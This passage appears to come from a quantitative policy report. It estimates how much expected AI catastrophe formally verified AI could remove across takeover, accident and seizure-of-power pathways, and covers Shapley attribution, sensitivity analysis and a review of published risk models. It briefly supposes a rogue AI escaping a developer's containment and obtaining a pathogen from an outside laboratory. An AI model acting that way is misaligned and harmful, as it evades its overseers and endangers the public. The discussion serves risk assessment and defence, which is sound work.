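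Seizures of power need separate treatment because *e* can be negative. Displacement applies to the attempts that verification blocks, but not to the extra ones it makes possible. Let *p* be the share of seizure risk in countries where parliament and the courts control the specification. Suppose, as in the earlier invented example, that verification prevents 60% of seizures there and adds 40% where the leader controls the specification. The net effect, which replaces *e* × (1 − *d*), is:

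0.6 × p × (1 − d) − 0.4 × (1 − p)

With *p* at 0.5 and *d* at 0.6, this comes to −0.08, so verified command systems would make seizures slightly more likely. The range for *p* is 0.25 to 0.75.

### Direct share and risk removed

The central estimate uses the midpoint of every range. For accidents under the accident-led weights, the calculation is 40% × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.55 × 0.95, or 7.3% of all expected catastrophe.

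| Weights | Direct share, central | Range | Risk removed, central | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover-led | 27% | 10% to 45% | 0.7 points | −1.1 to 7.5 |
| Accident-led | 51% | 30% to 72% | 8.6 points | 1.1 to 32.5 |
| Seizure-led | 41% | 20% to 62% | 0.8 points | −6.2 to 13.1 |

Under the takeover-led weights, about a quarter of the risk runs through high-stakes deployments, but verified AI in those deployments would be expected to remove less than 1% of the total risk. Takeover has 41% of the weight but contributes only a quarter of a percentage point to that reduction, because its *s* and *e* are low and its *d* is high.

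The accident-led result is about twelve times larger, and accidents account for 7.3 of its 8.6 points. Under the seizure-led weights, accidents have 5% of the weight but still provide the largest reduction in risk of any pathway, 0.9 points. Seizures of power add 0.8 points of risk, which cancels most of that reduction.

The ends of the ranges assume that every input is at its best value or every input is at its worst, which would be a major coincidence. In the worst case, leaders who plan coups adopt verified command systems widely while utilities hardly adopt verified controllers. That combination is unlikely but not absurd, since a leader who wants such a system can order it.

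For events with mass deaths, the highest plausible *s* is 0.6 for cyberattacks, and *s* for accidents is nearer 0.5. Using those values as the upper ends of the two ranges changes the top of the takeover-led and seizure-led direct shares by no more than one point.

### Adding the developers' own systems

If regulators also designate the systems in which developers train, test and use their models, *s* for takeover rises to 0.5–0.9 and *d* falls to 0.3–0.9. The range for *e* becomes 0.05–0.2, because developers could offer mostly proofs about containment.

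| Weights | Direct share | With developers | Risk removed | With developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover-led | 27% | 47% | 0.7 points | 1.1 points |
| Accident-led | 51% | 51% | 8.6 points | 8.6 points |
| Seizure-led | 41% | 50% | 0.8 points | 1.0 point |

The longer list adds 20 points to the takeover-led direct share but only about half a point to the risk removed. It would help more if engineers could prove more about how agents behave. If that raised *e* for takeover to 0.5, the takeover-led total would be 3.3 points.

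Some people would put far more of the burden on developers. One participant in the study by Saeri and colleagues compared them to social media platforms, saying that platforms are the best place to act against misinformation even though individuals spread it. If regulators acted on that view by designating the services that developers sell to the public, most misuse of AI would start in a designated deployment, and *s* would approach 1 on several pathways. But without a specification for a general chatbot, *e* would be close to zero. The direct share would then be very large, but a government could learn almost nothing from it about what verification could prevent.

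### Two checks on one catastrophe

Some catastrophes could be stopped at more than one place. Suppose a rogue AI escapes from a developer's systems and can only get a pathogen by having an outside laboratory make it. Either a containment proof at the developer or a gatekeeper at the laboratory would prevent all the deaths, so each has a 100% share of the prevention and the two shares add up to 200%.

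The Shapley value removes the excess. Each contributor's share is the average of what it adds when contributors join one at a time, taken over every possible order. If the developer's proof comes first, it prevents everything and the laboratory's gatekeeper adds nothing. If the gatekeeper comes first, it gets all the credit. The average is 50% each.

*Shapley values* (2019) recommends this rule to charitable donors. In one of its examples, Alice and Bob each give $1,000 to a project that needs both donations and produces 15 units of benefit. Each can claim all 15, for a total of 30, while the Shapley value gives each of them 7.5. They could instead fund two separate projects that produce 10 units each, 20 in total. But a donor who wants the largest personal claim will prefer 15 to 10 and stay with the shared project, even though it produces less benefit overall.

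That is a good argument about donors who compete for credit, but it doesn't apply to a government that decides on both checks, because the government can compare the totals directly. *Cooperative or Competitive Altruism, and Antisocial Counterfactuals* (Davidmanheim, 2023) quotes the philosopher William MacAskill's principle that the good an action does is the difference between what happens because of it and what would have happened anyway. That difference is the number to use for a decision about one check, and it depends on which checks already exist.

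Suppose containment would stop 20 of 100 such catastrophes, the laboratory's gatekeeper would stop half of whatever reaches it, and the two fail independently. The gatekeeper alone would stop 50. If containment is already in place, 80 remain and the gatekeeper stops 40. The gatekeeper's Shapley value is the average, 45, and containment's is 15, the average of 20 and 10. These add up to 60, the total that the two checks prevent together. But a minister deciding whether to pay for the gatekeeper needs to know whether it would prevent 50 or 40, and 45 is wrong in either case. The Shapley value is more useful afterwards, when two agencies report their results to parliament, because, as *Shapley values an introductory example* points out, shares that add up to the total avoid double-counting.

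The weights avoid this problem by placing each scenario in a single pathway, so a rogue AI's pathogen counts under takeover, not biological weapons. Similarly, *s* counts each scenario once, even if it involves several designated deployments. If 40% of takeovers needed a laboratory or an army, 80% started in a developer's systems, and the two were independent, the combined *s* would be 88% (1 − 0.6 × 0.2), not the 120% given by adding them.

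### Which input matters most

The next table varies one kind of input at a time across its full range, for all pathways together, and keeps the rest at their midpoints. Each entry is the risk removed, in percentage points, under the narrow definition, which excludes AI developers.

| Input varied | Takeover-led (central 0.7) | Accident-led (central 8.6) | Seizure-led (central 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
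| *s* | 0.2 to 1.1 | 5.7 to 11.5 | 0.5 to 1.1 |
| Adoption, *a* | 0.3 to 1.1 | 3.4 to 13.7 | 0.3 to 1.3 |
| Effectiveness, *e*, except for seizures | 0.0 to 1.4 | 4.3 to 12.8 | −0.2 to 1.8 |
| Displacement, *d* | 0.0 to 1.4 | 7.3 to 9.8 | −0.6 to 2.2 |
| Control of the specification, *p* | 0.4 to 0.9 | No change | −0.7 to 2.4 |

The estimate depends most on the choice of weights. Switching from the takeover-led to the accident-led set adds 7.9 points to the risk removed, while no single change made while keeping the takeover-led weights adds even one. Nearly all of the difference comes from the weight on accidents. Moving 10 points of weight from takeover to accidents in the takeover-led set would raise the risk removed from 0.7 to 2.4 points.

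Adoption has the largest effect under accident-led weights, and displacement and effectiveness matter about equally under takeover-led weights. Under seizure-led weights, the result depends most on who controls the specification, and verified AI does net harm if that is usually the leader. The share of risk that runs through places like grids and laboratories, *s*, does not have the largest effect in any column. Better evidence about *s* would therefore improve the estimate less than better evidence about what happens once a gatekeeper is in place.

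All of these figures leave out indirect effects. Under the takeover-led weights, indirect effects would equal the direct effect if they reduced total expected catastrophe by 0.7%. If a lasting agreement between states would prevent 80% of expected catastrophe, verified AI could achieve that reduction by making the agreement less than one percentage point more likely. Under the accident-led weights, matching the direct effect would require verified AI to raise the chance of agreement by about 11 percentage points, or cheap secure software to prevent nearly 29% of the harm from cyberattacks. Someone who mainly fears takeover therefore has more reason to care about the indirect effects than about any of the direct ones.

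### Published models of AI risk

Few published models could be used to check these results. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), which reports on a workshop, finds that scenarios for AI catastrophes have become more sophisticated but that few methods exist for assigning them probabilities or comparing their importance. It describes two techniques from the nuclear industry. A fault tree starts from an accident and works backwards through AND and OR gates to its causes, and an event tree starts from one failure and follows its possible consequences. A fault tree would represent the case of the rogue AI that needs a laboratory with an AND gate, since containment and the laboratory's check must both fail. The step-by-step models in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* have a similar structure but no probabilities.

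The closest match for the accident pathway is *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026), which breaks expected loss into three factors:

E[Loss] = P(F) × P(H | F, A) × E[S | H]

P(F) is the probability that the AI fails, the middle factor is the probability that a failure causes harm given the level of automation A, and the last factor is the expected severity of that harm. A gatekeeper mainly affects the middle factor. The paper provides a structure for *e* but no value, because it leaves testing with real data to future work.

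The most developed method for attacks comes from the research organisation SaferAI. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) multiply the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance that every step succeeds, and the damage from a success. Experts give a most likely value and an interval for each quantity. A Monte Carlo simulation then draws values at random from the resulting distributions many times to show the spread of possible results. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) applies the method in nine models of cyberattacks, with estimates from human experts and from language models acting as experts.

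These models estimate how much AI adds to the damage from an attack, but not which deployments the attack passes through. If someone marked whether each step runs through a designated deployment, the models could produce a value for *s*, which would be much better than a range based on judgement. Murray and colleagues don't claim that their method works for diffuse harms such as disruption of the labour market, so it probably wouldn't help with gradual disempowerment.

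If the inputs are independent and symmetric around their midpoints, a Monte Carlo simulation would average out to the central estimates, because the average of a product of independent quantities is the product of their averages. The simulation would mostly show how rarely the extremes occur. But the inputs are probably not independent. A world that agrees on wide adoption would also leave attackers fewer alternatives, so high *a* would go with low *d*.

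Biology has the most forecasts of any pathway. For *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, 46 specialists and 22 generalist forecasters estimated the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people. The median specialist put it at 0.3%. If language models reach several hypothetical capabilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test, that estimate rises to 1.5%, of which only the added 1.2 percentage points are due to AI.

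The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports a later survey in which forecasters said the chance of an outbreak would be only twice as high if a laboratory trial showed a fivefold gain from chatbots. They evidently think that much of the risk doesn't depend on a novice's laboratory skill. That is consistent with attributing more of the risk of the largest attacks to well-resourced groups.

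The specialists' figures also allow a rough check on the accident-led weights. If AI added 1.2 points of risk every year from 2028 to 2050, the chance of at least one such epidemic would be about 24%. The median expert on the institute's 2026 panel gave 62% for any AI-caused event with 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage over a similar period, so epidemics would account for nearly two fifths of that. The accident-led weights give biological weapons only 10%. Raising that to 40%, and reducing the other pathways in proportion, lowers the risk removed from 8.6 to 6.2 points. The comparison probably overstates the weight of biological weapons, because the 1.5% estimate depends on capabilities that models may not reach by 2028, biosecurity specialists may be more pessimistic than the wider panel, and "human-caused" also covers laboratory accidents, where verified AI does much better.
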